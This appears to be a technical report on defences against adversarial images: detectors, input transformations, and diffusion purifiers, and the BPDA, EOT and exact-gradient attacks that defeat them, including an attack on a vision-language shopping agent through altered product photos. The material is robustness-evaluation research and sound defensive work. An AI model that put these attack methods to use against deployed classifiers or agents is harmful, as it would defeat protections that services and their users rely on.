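For 12 of 14 published detectors, the reported detection rates implied a classifier more robust than any that existed, most by a wide margin. None of the detectors' papers mentioned such a breakthrough, and the rates more likely came from testing against weak attacks. Tramèr treats results on fixed images as if they were claims about the worst case, and some designers could object that they had claimed to catch only the attacks they tested. Even so, a detection rate is of little use for protection if it holds only against attackers who ignore the detector.

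A detector can pass the check and still be easy to evade. "Odds are Odd" was one of the two detectors that passed, yet the attack that copied a clean image's scores had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

The same formula gives the late-2026 verifier a robust accuracy of about 31% on CIFAR-10, where it wrongly rejects about 5.6% of clean images, accepts 57.2% of successful L∞ attacks and protects a classifier with a 6.6% error rate. That result is entirely believable, but it is less than half of the 66.56% that the best adversarially trained classifier on RobustBench had reached by 2021 at the same budget, without rejecting any images. The verifier's advantage is that it leaves the original classifier's clean accuracy almost intact. An AUROC alone is not enough to do this calculation for GraphRectify.

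### Changes that define no metric

The proof works for any metric, not just the L∞ and L2 norms. It fails when the limit on the attacker doesn't behave like a distance, and Tramèr gives adversarial patches as an example. Suppose an attacker may repaint one small square of an image. Repainting a square in the top left corner turns $x$ into $\hat x$, and repainting another in the bottom right turns $\hat x$ into $x'$. Both changes are small, but $x$ and $x'$ differ in opposite corners, and the only square that covers both is the whole image, so the triangle inequality does not hold. A detector that is robust to single patches is not guaranteed to handle $x'$ correctly. It may accept $x'$ with a wrong label, and the slow classifier would then return that label.

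Tramèr makes this point only about patches. The extension below to warps, colour changes and restyling is this report's own reasoning, not a published finding.

The proof requires that the search can reach the original image from the attack image and that it never reaches an image on which the detector is unreliable. A metric guarantees both conditions. With warps, the first can fail because moving pixels to positions between the grid points blends neighbouring values and loses fine detail, so there may be no second warp that restores the original exactly. The second can fail if two permitted changes in a row produce a change that the attacker could not have made in one step.

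An attack that falls outside a pixel-norm bound can still be bounded by another metric. If the limit is on the Euclidean distance between two images' feature vectors, the triangle inequality holds and the proof applies unchanged, however much the pixels differ. A limit on style alone is less helpful, because two unrelated pictures can have the same style statistics and therefore a style distance of zero. A ball defined by that distance would contain images with different correct labels, so no detector could be robust in the required sense.

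The argument can be repaired, at a price. Let $T(x)$ be the set of images that an attacker can make from $x$, including $x$ itself. When the detector rejects $\hat x$, let the slow classifier search for an accepted image $x'$ from which an attacker could have made $\hat x$. The original is always one of these. The answer is guaranteed to be correct if the detector is robust on every $x'$ for which

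$$T(x)\cap T(x')\neq\varnothing$$

or, in words, on every image that an attacker could turn into the same picture as $x$. For a metric with budget $\varepsilon/2$, the triangle inequality places all of these images within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, which gives Tramèr's theorem again. For warps or restyling, the set may be much larger than $T(x)$, and a test that only attacks $x$ covers $T(x)$ and nothing more.

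A reviewer therefore can't check a claim about detecting warping attacks by halving the attack budget and comparing the result with a robust classifier. Detection is no easier without this check, but implausible claims are harder to spot quickly, so a tester has to attack the detector directly, using warps that fool the classifier and also lower the detector's suspicion score.

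## Compressing, smoothing and randomising the image

Input transformations never reject an image, so they raise no false alarms. But they degrade clean images, which may be nearly all of a service's inputs. The simplest are ordinary image-processing steps, including those that feature squeezing uses to detect attacks.

### JPEG compression

JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, from completely flat to finely striped. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Decoding multiplies that number by the step size. With a step size of 10, a strength of 43 becomes 40. If an attack raises the strength to 44, the change disappears because 44 also becomes 40, but a strength of 46 becomes 50.

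JPEG generally uses larger step sizes for fine patterns, so it mainly removes noise that varies quickly from pixel to pixel and largely preserves slow changes in colour or brightness. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) identifies this loss of fine detail as the main reason compression helps.

In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) compressed FGSM images at quality 75 out of 100. On clean photographs, their classifier gave its top label an average probability of about 0.6. A change of 1/255 cut that label's probability to below 0.15, and compression brought it back to just over 0.4. After changes of 5/255 or 10/255, compression made almost no difference. They also took the pixel changes that JPEG makes, shuffled their positions, and added them to the attack images as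 noise. This didn't help, so the benefit depends on where JPEG makes its changes as well as their size.

The loss in clean accuracy from compression depends on the quality setting. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, measured this loss for an AI agent that chooses products on simulated shopping pages. Compression lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage point at quality 95, 3.0 points at quality 60 and 7.5 points at quality 10.

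### Fewer colours

Colour-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. For $b$ bits and values between 0 and 1, Xu and colleagues compute

$$T(x)=\frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^b-1)\,x\big)}{2^b-1}$$

With 3 bits there are eight levels, which on the 0–255 scale are 0, 36, 73, 109, 146 and so on. A pixel value of 100 rounds to 109. If an attacker adds 3, the resulting 103 also rounds to 109, which removes the change. If the attacker adds 30, the resulting 130 rounds to 146, so the change grows from 30 to 37.

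As with 4-bit colour, even a small change grows if it crosses a rounding boundary, such as the one at 127.5 between the levels 109 and 146. If pixel values are spread evenly, a change of 3 steps moves about 8% of them across a boundary. When a whole region is brightened by 3 steps, those pixels jump a full level and the rest don't change, so the region's average brightness still rises by about 3 steps after rounding.

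The table shows accuracy on clean images and on images from several attacks that ignored the transformation, as Xu and colleagues measured it.

| Transformation | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 2.3% | 69.7% | 2.8% |
| 5-bit colour | 94.6% | 20.6% | 69.4% | 30.6% |
| 4-bit colour | 93.1% | 44.8% | 68.0% | 52.1% |
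| Median filter, 2×2 pixels | 89.3% | 77.3% | 65.4% | 68.1% |
| Non-local means | 91.2% | 53.0% | 65.4% | 57.1% |

These averages combine very different results for different attacks. With 4-bit colour, accuracy on ImageNet was above 80% for L2 Carlini-Wagner images but only 4% for BIM images, although BIM had changed no pixel value by more than about 1/255. BIM had made the classifier almost completely confident in the wrong label, so disrupting part of the perturbation was not enough to restore the right one.

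### Blurring and rebuilding

Blurring replaces each pixel with a summary of its neighbourhood, such as the average or the median. If an attack adds 3 to one pixel and subtracts 3 from the next, averaging cancels the changes, but if it adds 3 to both, the change remains. Blurring also removes real detail. The 2×2 median filter in the table lowers clean accuracy by 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 on ImageNet.

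*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) proposed two more elaborate versions. Total variance minimisation ignores a random half of the pixels and builds the smoothest image that roughly matches the rest. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from a database of a million 5×5 patches of clean photographs. The quilted image contains none of the attacker's pixels, but those pixels still determine which patches the method selects. Even after retraining on transformed images, the classifier's accuracy on clean ImageNet images was 66.3% with total variance minimisation and 69.7% with quilting, compared with about 76% for the ordinary classifier.

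### Random resizing, cropping and noise

Resizing and cropping move an attack's pattern more than they erase it. A pattern tuned to one exact alignment with the network's filters may stop working when it shifts by a few pixels.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, enlarged each 299×299 image to a random size of up to 330×330, then placed it at a random position on a black 331×331 canvas. This gives 12,528 possible outputs per image. On photographs that the plain networks had all labelled correctly, accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.3%. Against attackers who didn't know about the defence, randomisation raised accuracy from about 0% to at least 96.9% on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images. It worked less well on FGSM images with a budget of 10/255, where the three ordinarily trained networks were between 46% and 71% accurate.

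Guo and colleagues' cropping defence takes 30 random crops of 90×90 pixels from a 224×224 image, enlarges them and averages the predictions. It labelled 40% to 60% of attack images correctly, but accuracy on clean images fell to 65.4%.

Adding random noise to an image leaves the attacker's changes in place but is meant to mask them. On the shopping pages, Lin and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 16/255 lowered performance on clean images by 3.4 points, and noise with a standard deviation of 32/255 lowered it by 6.5 points.

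### Why standard attacks fail against these steps

PGD follows the gradient of the classifier's loss, written here as $L(z)$ for an image $z$. With a transformation $T$ in front of the classifier, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L(T(x))=J_T(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(z)\Big|_{z=T(x)}$$

where $J_T(x)$ lists how much each output pixel of $T$ moves when each input pixel moves slightly. Rounding is flat everywhere except at the boundaries between levels, so all of these numbers are zero. The gradient is then zero too, and PGD never leaves its starting point.

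Rounding leaves the classifier itself as vulnerable as before. With 3-bit colour and a budget of 8/255, an attacker can push about 44% of evenly spread pixel values across a rounding boundary, which changes each of them by a whole level. The attack images still exist, but PGD gets no gradient information about where to find them, which researchers call gradient masking.

Guo and colleagues argued that a good transformation should be random and have no usable gradient. They thought median filtering was probably weak because an attacker can compute gradients through it. Xie and colleagues wrote that attacking all 12,528 patterns at once was "computationally impossible".

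*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design, and it distinguishes three causes and offers a remedy for each. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as when a defence uses rounding. Stochastic gradients change with each random draw. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs many computations in sequence, as some generative purifiers do.

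### BPDA

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real transformation when computing the classifier's output, but replaces it with a smooth stand-in $g$ when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x L(T(x))\approx J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(z)\Big|_{z=T(x)}$$

Most transformations return an image close to the original, so the simplest stand-in is $g(x)=x$. The formula then becomes

$$\nabla_x L(T(x))\approx \nabla_z L(z)\Big|_{z=T(x)}$$

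The attacker transforms the image, computes the ordinary gradient at the result and applies it to the untransformed image. This is a sensible approximation for rounding because the output rises by one level whenever the input rises by one level, so the average slope is 1 even though the slope at almost every point is 0.

Suppose a pixel has the value 122 and brightening it would raise the loss. The true gradient through 3-bit rounding is zero, but BPDA's approximate gradient is positive, so the attacker brightens the pixel in steps of 2, to 124, 126 and 128. The first two steps leave the rounded value at 109, and the third moves it to 146. Because individual steps can be useless or wrong, BPDA often needs more of them than ordinary PGD.

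The attacker must keep the real transformation in the forward computation. *Obfuscated Gradients* reports that using the stand-in for both the forward and backward computations made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

### EOT

A random defence gives a different gradient on every run. If four draws give gradients of 3, −1, 2 and −2 for the same pixel, a single draw has an even chance of pointing the wrong way. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages them instead, which gives 0.5. The method works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

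$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x L(t(x))\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(t_i(x))$$

Here $t_1,\dots,t_k$ are random draws of the transformation, and the attacker draws new ones at every step. If the transformation is both random and non-differentiable, as quilting is, the attacker applies BPDA within each term of the sum.

Xie and colleagues tested their defence against an attack on a fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy. That attack overfitted to those patterns. EOT with newly drawn patterns cut accuracy to 0% at a budget of about 8/255, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Attackers don't need to try all 12,528 patterns, because a change that works on a random sample of them usually works on the rest.

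### Nine defences from 2018

*Obfuscated Gradients* tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks circumvented six of these completely and one partially. The table gives the accuracy that remained. The datasets and budgets differ, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Defence | What defeated it | Accuracy left |
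|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | BPDA | 0% |
| Cropping, colour depth, JPEG, total variance and quilting | BPDA, EOT or both | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | EOT | 0% |
| Randomly switching off units in the network | EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | High-confidence attack images | 5% |
| PixelDefend (a generative purifier) | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (a generative purifier) | BPDA, partially | 55% |
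| Adversarial training | Nothing | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Nothing | 15% |

The two defences whose claims held up both changed the classifier through adversarial training. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, made adversarial training less effective. Its designers combined the two, training the model on images from their own attack, and reported 80% accuracy. Because the model had been trained against a weak attack, BPDA reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below the result for adversarial training alone.

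The paper lists five signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

- A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds attack images that gradient methods miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Each sign is good evidence of a broken test, but the absence of all five proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers had started treating the list as a sufficient test, although some defences that mask their gradients show none of the signs.

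### Shopping agents in 2026

Transformations have become popular again as a defence for AI agents that read web pages. In November 2026, Lin and colleagues tested an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. Each simulated page showed five products, and the agent had to choose the one that matched a search. The attacker tried to make the agent choose one of the wrong products and could change that product's photograph by up to 64/255 per pixel value. Changes that large are visible, but two annotators identified the altered products at least as accurately as the originals, so the images still count as adversarial examples.

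The first attacker didn't know about the defence and prepared eight versions of each photograph. The agent had to choose correctly against the most effective one. The second attacker started from that version and optimised it through the defence for 60 more steps, using BPDA for JPEG and EOT for noise.

| Defence | Accuracy, unaware attacker | Accuracy, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
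| Noise, standard deviation 16/255 | 39.6% | 12.1% |

The sample was only 60 pages, and JPEG's result fell from 24 correct choices to 5. The 95% intervals for the two results still don't overlap, but some of the drop may come from the extra optimisation and not from knowledge of the defence. Accuracy with the defences was also low to begin with, since 40% is not far above the agent's accuracy of at most 28% without any defence.

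An attacker doesn't need to know the exact settings. Three of the eight versions were already designed to survive random compression, rescaling, noise and blur, which websites often apply. Lin and colleagues ran a separate test on photographs containing text, with a budget of 8/255, and compressed the images at quality 20. Accuracy was 66.9% against attackers who had prepared for qualities from 60 to 95, but adding an attack image prepared for qualities from 10 to 95 lowered it to 57.1%. Zhang and colleagues also altered their images during optimisation to help the attacks transfer to commercial models.

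### Learned compression and realism

Newer compressors use neural networks: an encoder reduces the image to a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. Designers can train the pair only to minimise distortion, the difference between the rebuilt image and the original. They can also train it to maximise realism, which is how closely the rebuilt images as a group resemble natural ones. A decoder trained only to minimise distortion tends to blur detail it can't recover, while one also trained for realism replaces that detail with something new but plausible, such as different leaf texture on a tree.

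Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, placed several compressors in front of an ImageNet classifier and attacked the combination with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. They computed gradients in three ways: through the compressor itself (or a smooth version of JPEG), with BPDA using $g(x)=x$, and with BPDA using a network trained to imitate the compressor. The compressors included Hyperprior, which aims only at low distortion, HiFiC, a counterpart designed for realistic output, and CRDR, which has an adjustable realism setting.

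| Compressor | Clean | Unaware attacker | Direct gradient | BPDA, $g(x)=x$ | BPDA, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 60.8% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 27.2% | 78.7% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 56.8% | 6.7% | 32.2% | 8.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.1% | 8.6% | 33.6% | 12.1% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 57.4% | 23.9% | 50.8% | 26.6% |

Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. An attack using its own gradients failed, so the defence would have looked nearly perfect if no other attack had been tried. Räber and colleagues got similar results when they replaced those gradients with random numbers, but almost every attack succeeded when they used the imitation network.

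High realism makes CRDR harder to attack whichever gradient the attacker uses. Räber and colleagues suggest this is because realistic images contain fewer of the artefacts that confuse classifiers, and because the invented detail can hide the attacker's noise. An attacker therefore has to find a change that survives compression and also alters the decoder's output.

Ten steps were too few to measure how much protection this gives. In a longer test on 5,000 images, 400 steps cut the accuracy of high-realism CRDR from 24.4% to 6.5% at 8/255, and from 36.1% to 19.2% at 4/255. The low-realism setting was only 7.7% accurate at 4/255. Its lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the whole gap, since it preserved 17% of that accuracy, compared with 31% for high realism.

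Some masking may remain, because the loss surface with CRDR was about six times as uneven as that of the classifier alone. This was true at both realism settings, so realism doesn't seem to add masking, but a better attack could still lower both results. Räber and colleagues also placed CRDR in front of the top 11 robust classifiers on RobustBench, and it reduced the accuracy of every one.

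## Purifying the image with a generative model

Purification uses a generative model trained on clean images to redraw each input before classification. Learned compressors also generate some of the detail in the images they return, but for purification this is the main purpose. The attacker's changes should disappear if the model can't reproduce them.

### Autoencoders and GANs

Early purifiers used denoising autoencoders, which learn to turn damaged images into clean ones, or models such as PixelDefend's, which predict an image one pixel at a time. *Defense-GAN* (2018) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator $G$ turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. For an input $x$, the defence searches for

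$$z^*=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$$

and gives the classifier $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. The search takes a fixed number of gradient steps from each of several random starting points.

The generator is trained only on clean images, so it should be unable to reproduce the attacker's noise, but it may also fail to reproduce the photograph. *Defense-GAN* acknowledges that a poorly trained GAN reduces accuracy on both clean and attacked images, and that the numbers of steps and starting points are hard to choose without knowing the attack. According to *LightPure* (2024), researchers usually attribute the weakness of such purifiers to a lack of randomness and to mode collapse, in which a GAN learns to produce only part of the variety in its training images. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) points out that an attack image produced by a generative model contains no added noise, so Defense-GAN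 may have nothing to remove.

BPDA had already defeated PixelDefend and partly defeated Defense-GAN, but interest in purification revived when diffusion models began to produce much better images.

### Adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove random noise from images. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, the purifier that most later studies attack or try to improve. It begins by adding noise to the input:

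$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number $t$ rises. When $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$, the formula multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, an attacker's change of 8/255 on the usual 0–1 scale becomes about 0.06, so the noise is roughly five times as large.

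The model then removes the noise in small steps:

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t z$$

The network's output $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ estimates the noise in $x_t$, and $\alpha_t=\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ describes a single step. Each step subtracts a little of the estimated noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, $\sigma_t z$. Because the fresh noise is random, purifying the same image twice gives different results.

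A diffusion model generates a new image by starting from pure noise. A purifier must preserve what its input image shows, so DiffPure adds noise for only 7.5% to 15% of the full number of steps, depending on the dataset.

### Choosing the noise level

The noise must be strong enough to remove the attack but weak enough to preserve the image features the classifier uses. *ADBM* (2024) reports that adding more noise steadily raised DiffPure's robustness and lowered its accuracy on clean images.

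In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with an attacker who knew which random numbers the purifier would use. For a small random change to the image, the last column of the table gives the change's size after purification as a share of its size before.

| Noise steps | Robust accuracy, L∞ 8/255 | Size of a small change after purification |
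|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 55% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 42% |
| 50 | 8.6% | 30% |
| 100 | 23.7% | 23% |
| 150 | 35.3% | 20% |

Liu and Wei found that purification moves an attack image further from the clean original, although the usual explanation is that it moves the image closer. With 100 noise steps, the average L2 distance from the clean image rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 afterwards, and a standard measure of visual similarity fell.

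A better proposed explanation is that purification makes the attacker's change much smaller, even though it moves the whole picture. When the random numbers are fixed, the purifier draws neighbouring images together. A cloud of altered copies with an average radius of 1.00 shrank to 0.24. Different random numbers draw the copies towards a different point, so a single image purified many times with different random numbers spread out to a radius of 3.28. A version that skipped the noising and ran only the denoising steps did better against the same attacker, with 34.9% accuracy at 100 steps, which suggests that masking the attack with noise is not essential.

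Liu and Wei's analysis implies that the purifier mostly removes changes that make an image look unnatural and largely preserves those that turn one natural image into another. Pixel noise makes an image look unnatural, but a change of lighting or colour may not.

### The same purifier at 81% and 51%

DiffPure's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) lists DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as 81.40% under BPDA with EOT and 51.25% under PGD with EOT.

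The attacks differ in more than their gradients. BPDA ran for 50 iterations and averaged 15 random draws per gradient, while PGD ran for 20 iterations and averaged 20 draws. Clean accuracy also differs (89.02% and 91.41%), so the purifier's settings or the test images must have differed. Wesego and Rooshenas describe rerunning only one competing purifier, which wasn't DiffPure, so the DiffPure figures may come from separate earlier studies. Still, PGD did far more damage in fewer iterations, which suggests that the gradient is the main cause of the difference.

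Du, Hill and Cai (2026) make a fairer comparison in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. They attacked the same purifier on the same 510 images with BPDA and with PGD using exact gradients. They used 20 draws per gradient for both attacks and classified each final image from 50 purifications. Accuracy was 86.08% under BPDA and 41.76% under PGD.

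On the backward pass, BPDA usually replaces the defence with $g(x)=x$. This approximation suits rounding much better than it suits a diffusion purifier, which removes most of some changes and little of others. The resulting gradient doesn't reflect this difference, so the attack probably uses much of its perturbation budget on changes that the purifier mostly removes.

### Fitting the exact gradient into memory

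Testers had a practical reason for using approximations. The chain rule passes the gradient back through the purifier one step at a time:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}\cdot\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}$$

Computing the last factor requires the network's activations at step $t$. Standard software keeps the activations from every step until the backward pass, and for 100 runs of a large network they can easily exceed a graphics card's memory.

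To save memory, DiffPure's original evaluation computed gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards through the purification process. These gradients are only approximate, and DiffPure scored 70.64% in that evaluation. Other testers attacked a version of the purifier with fewer denoising steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) added losses at intermediate steps.

Gradient checkpointing computes the exact gradient through the purifier. The attacker saves only the image and the random noise at each step. During the backward pass, the attacker reruns one step, computes its gradient, discards the activations and moves to the step before. In Du and colleagues' measurements, GPU memory use stayed constant however many steps the purifier took, and the running time roughly doubled.

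They took those measurements on a purifier that needs the method even more than DiffPure does. It uses an energy-based model, which assigns low energy to natural images and high energy to unnatural ones, and moves each input towards lower energy in 1,500 small, noisy steps. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps. The purifier had kept 49.8% accuracy under attack with BPDA, but attacking with the exact gradient reduced it to 6.1%.

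Exact gradients are easy to get wrong in code. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in every earlier implementation they examined. In some, rounding could make the forward and backward passes use slightly different time steps. In others, the attacker averaged too few random draws, or the code ignored one of the ways the input affected the result.

That last error affected MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. An attacker can therefore influence the output only through the guidance. The guidance is itself a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which standard software omits unless the programmer requests them. The original paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy. When the attack included the missing derivatives, accuracy was 25.78%, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications.

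Tests of DiffPure with exact gradients agree quite well. When the final image is purified only once, Kassis and colleagues reported 48.05% accuracy, Du and colleagues 45.69% and *ADBM* 45.83%. An earlier study, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), reported 46.84%. DiffPure's original claim was more than 20 points too high, but the defence still substantially protects a classifier that would otherwise score 0%. It protects better against small L2 changes, with 77.65% accuracy over 50 purifications at an L2 budget of 0.5.

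### Submitting the same image again

A random purifier may label an attack image correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. An attacker who needs only one success, for example to get past a login check, can keep submitting it. If the purifier fails on 10% of independent draws, the chance of at least one failure in ten submissions is

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$$

In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, purifying each image ten times. Accuracy averaged 42.54% over all draws, but only 22.66% of images were classified correctly in all ten.

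If every image had the same 42.54% chance of surviving each draw, only about 0.02% would have survived all ten. The measured figure is much higher because the purifier gets some images right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. Resubmission helps the attacker most with the images in between.

DiffPure's average accuracy on clean images was 90.98%, but it classified only 76.56% of them correctly on all ten draws. Part of the fall to 22.66% therefore comes from the purifier's own unreliability.

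Kassis and colleagues suggest that the defence also use repetition, by purifying each input several times and taking a majority vote. If an image fails on 10% of runs, the chance of six or more failures in ten runs is about 1 in 7,000. If it fails on most runs, voting makes the wrong answer more consistent. The table shows how DiffPure and GDMP performed on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. GDMP is a similar purifier that keeps pulling the image towards the original input during denoising.

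| Purifier | Gradient | Correct on all ten draws | Majority of ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure | Exact | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | Exact | 7.03% | 16.80% |

The scores for all ten draws probably understate the defence's accuracy, and the majority votes are a safer guide. The test purified the image ten times at each of up to 100 attack steps and stopped at the first failure, so an image could face up to 1,000 draws. If each draw had a 0.1% chance of failure, the image would fail at least once in 1,000 draws about 63% of the time, but an attacker who then submitted it ten times would succeed only about 1% of the time. Du and colleagues avoid this problem by saving the final attack images and purifying them again. When they did this for DiffAttack, DiffPure's accuracy was 61.57%, compared with the 46.88% that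 *DiffAttack* had reported.

Resubmission is also one of the few attacks that a stateful detector should catch easily, since the queries are identical. Kassis and colleagues reply that many services, such as spam filters, keep no record of past queries.

### How much protection randomness gives

A defender can fairly keep fresh random numbers secret, and Liu and Wei measured how much this helps. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 71.9% when the purifier drew new random numbers and 23.7% when it reused the ones from the attack. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy under BPDA was 63.7% with new numbers and 29.5% with reused ones.

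Liu and Wei attribute the difference to gradient masking and treat only the lower figures as genuine robustness. That seems too strict for a service that allows one attempt, because a real attacker can't know the random draw in advance, but it is a reasonable warning for a service that allows thousands of attempts.

EOT's averaged gradient can be a poor guide when different draws have different weaknesses. If the attack needs to brighten a pixel for one draw and darken it for another, the two gradients cancel. Liu and Wei found that the changes produced by PGD with EOT had a correlation of only 0.17 with the changes that worked best against a particular draw.

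*DiffHammer* presents an attack designed to avoid this. At each step, it estimates which purifications share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight. It reduced DiffPure's average accuracy to 42.54%, compared with 52.73% for PGD with ordinary averaging. Kassis and colleagues dispute the need for it. When they ran both kinds of attack with their corrected gradients, the majority-vote results for DiffPure differed by only 3 images out of 256. DiffHammer was less effective against GDMP, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with 16.80% for the ordinary attack. Its original advantage may therefore have come partly from compensating for faulty gradients.

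Wang and colleagues also placed purifiers in front of adversarially trained classifiers, hoping to combine the benefits of both. Without purification, one such classifier was 60.0% accurate under attack. With DiffPure added, its average accuracy fell to 51.75% under the strongest attack, and only about 35% of images were classified correctly in all ten draws. As with learned compression, the extra component mostly weakened an already robust classifier.

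### Steering the diffusion model

Purification has a theoretical argument behind it, and Kassis and colleagues attack that as well. If the model had learned the distribution of natural images perfectly, the probability of turning an input $x$ into a purified image $\hat x$ would be proportional to

$$p(\hat x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bar\alpha_t\,\|\hat x-x\|_2^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

Here $p(\hat x)$ is the probability of $\hat x$ among natural images. The exponential gives more weight to results close to the input. An image full of adversarial noise has a very low $p$, so the purifier should almost never return one.

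Kassis and colleagues object that the purifier uses a neural network's estimates in place of the true distribution, and that attackers can exploit the network's errors. Their theorem concerns an attack that follows the classifier's loss back through every denoising step. Such an attack changes the input to maximise

$$\Pr\big(\text{wrong label}\mid \hat x\big)\quad\text{averaged over the purifier's random outputs } \hat x$$

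Because the input influences the network's output at every step, the attacker gradually changes the whole denoising path, and the purifier produces images that the classifier gets wrong. On this view, the attack targets the diffusion model and may not need any special weakness in the classifier.

The argument removes a guarantee, but it shows little about how far an attacker with a limited budget can change the path. The proof describes the network's weights as depending on the input, but the weights are fixed and only the outputs change. Any attack on two networks in sequence also changes the output of the first, so the theorem would apply whether an attacker could change the purifier's output a lot or hardly at all.

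In the experiments, purification gave partial protection against norm-bounded attacks. Majority-vote accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 39.45%, so the attacks often succeeded but failed on many images. On ImageNet, with a bound of 4/255, voting over eight purifications left between 30% and 33% accuracy. Kassis and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy to randomness diluting fine pixel noise. Their low-frequency attack, which has no pixel-norm limit, reduces accuracy much further.

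### Optimising the image at test time

Some newer purifiers treat the pixels as quantities to adjust. They start from the input $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ and search for an image $x$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x-x_{\mathrm{adv}}\|_2^2+\lambda R(x)$$

The first term keeps the image close to the input, and $R(x)$ is large when the image looks unnatural.

TARO, which Wesego and Rooshenas published in May 2026, uses a diffusion model to supply the second term. In its simplest form, each round has four steps:

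- Add a little noise to the current image and denoise it in one step. This gives a fine estimate $u_f$, which preserves detail but may preserve some of the attack.
- Add more noise to another copy and denoise that. The coarse estimate $u_c$ contains less of the attack but also less detail.
- Combine the two into a target, $u_c+\gamma(u_f-u_c)$.
- Move the image's pixels towards the target.

The main CIFAR-10 tests used 20 rounds and $\gamma=1.4$. At that $\gamma$, if the coarse estimate of a pixel is 100 and the fine estimate is 110, the target is 114, so the method exaggerates whatever the fine estimate restores. A variant called TARO-3 adds an estimate at a middle noise level.

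Under PGD with EOT at 8/255, TARO-2 (the version with two estimates) had 88.27% accuracy, and TARO-3 had 88.57%. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same size in the paper's table scored 66.01%. Both TARO versions were about 93.4% accurate on clean images.

Combining noise levels may contribute less to this than the paper suggests. When $\gamma=1$, the coarse estimate cancels out of the target and only the fine one remains. That setting gave 85.93% robust accuracy, compared with 87.04% at $\gamma=1.5$, a gap smaller than the reported variation between trials. At $\gamma=3$, accuracy fell to 55.79%.

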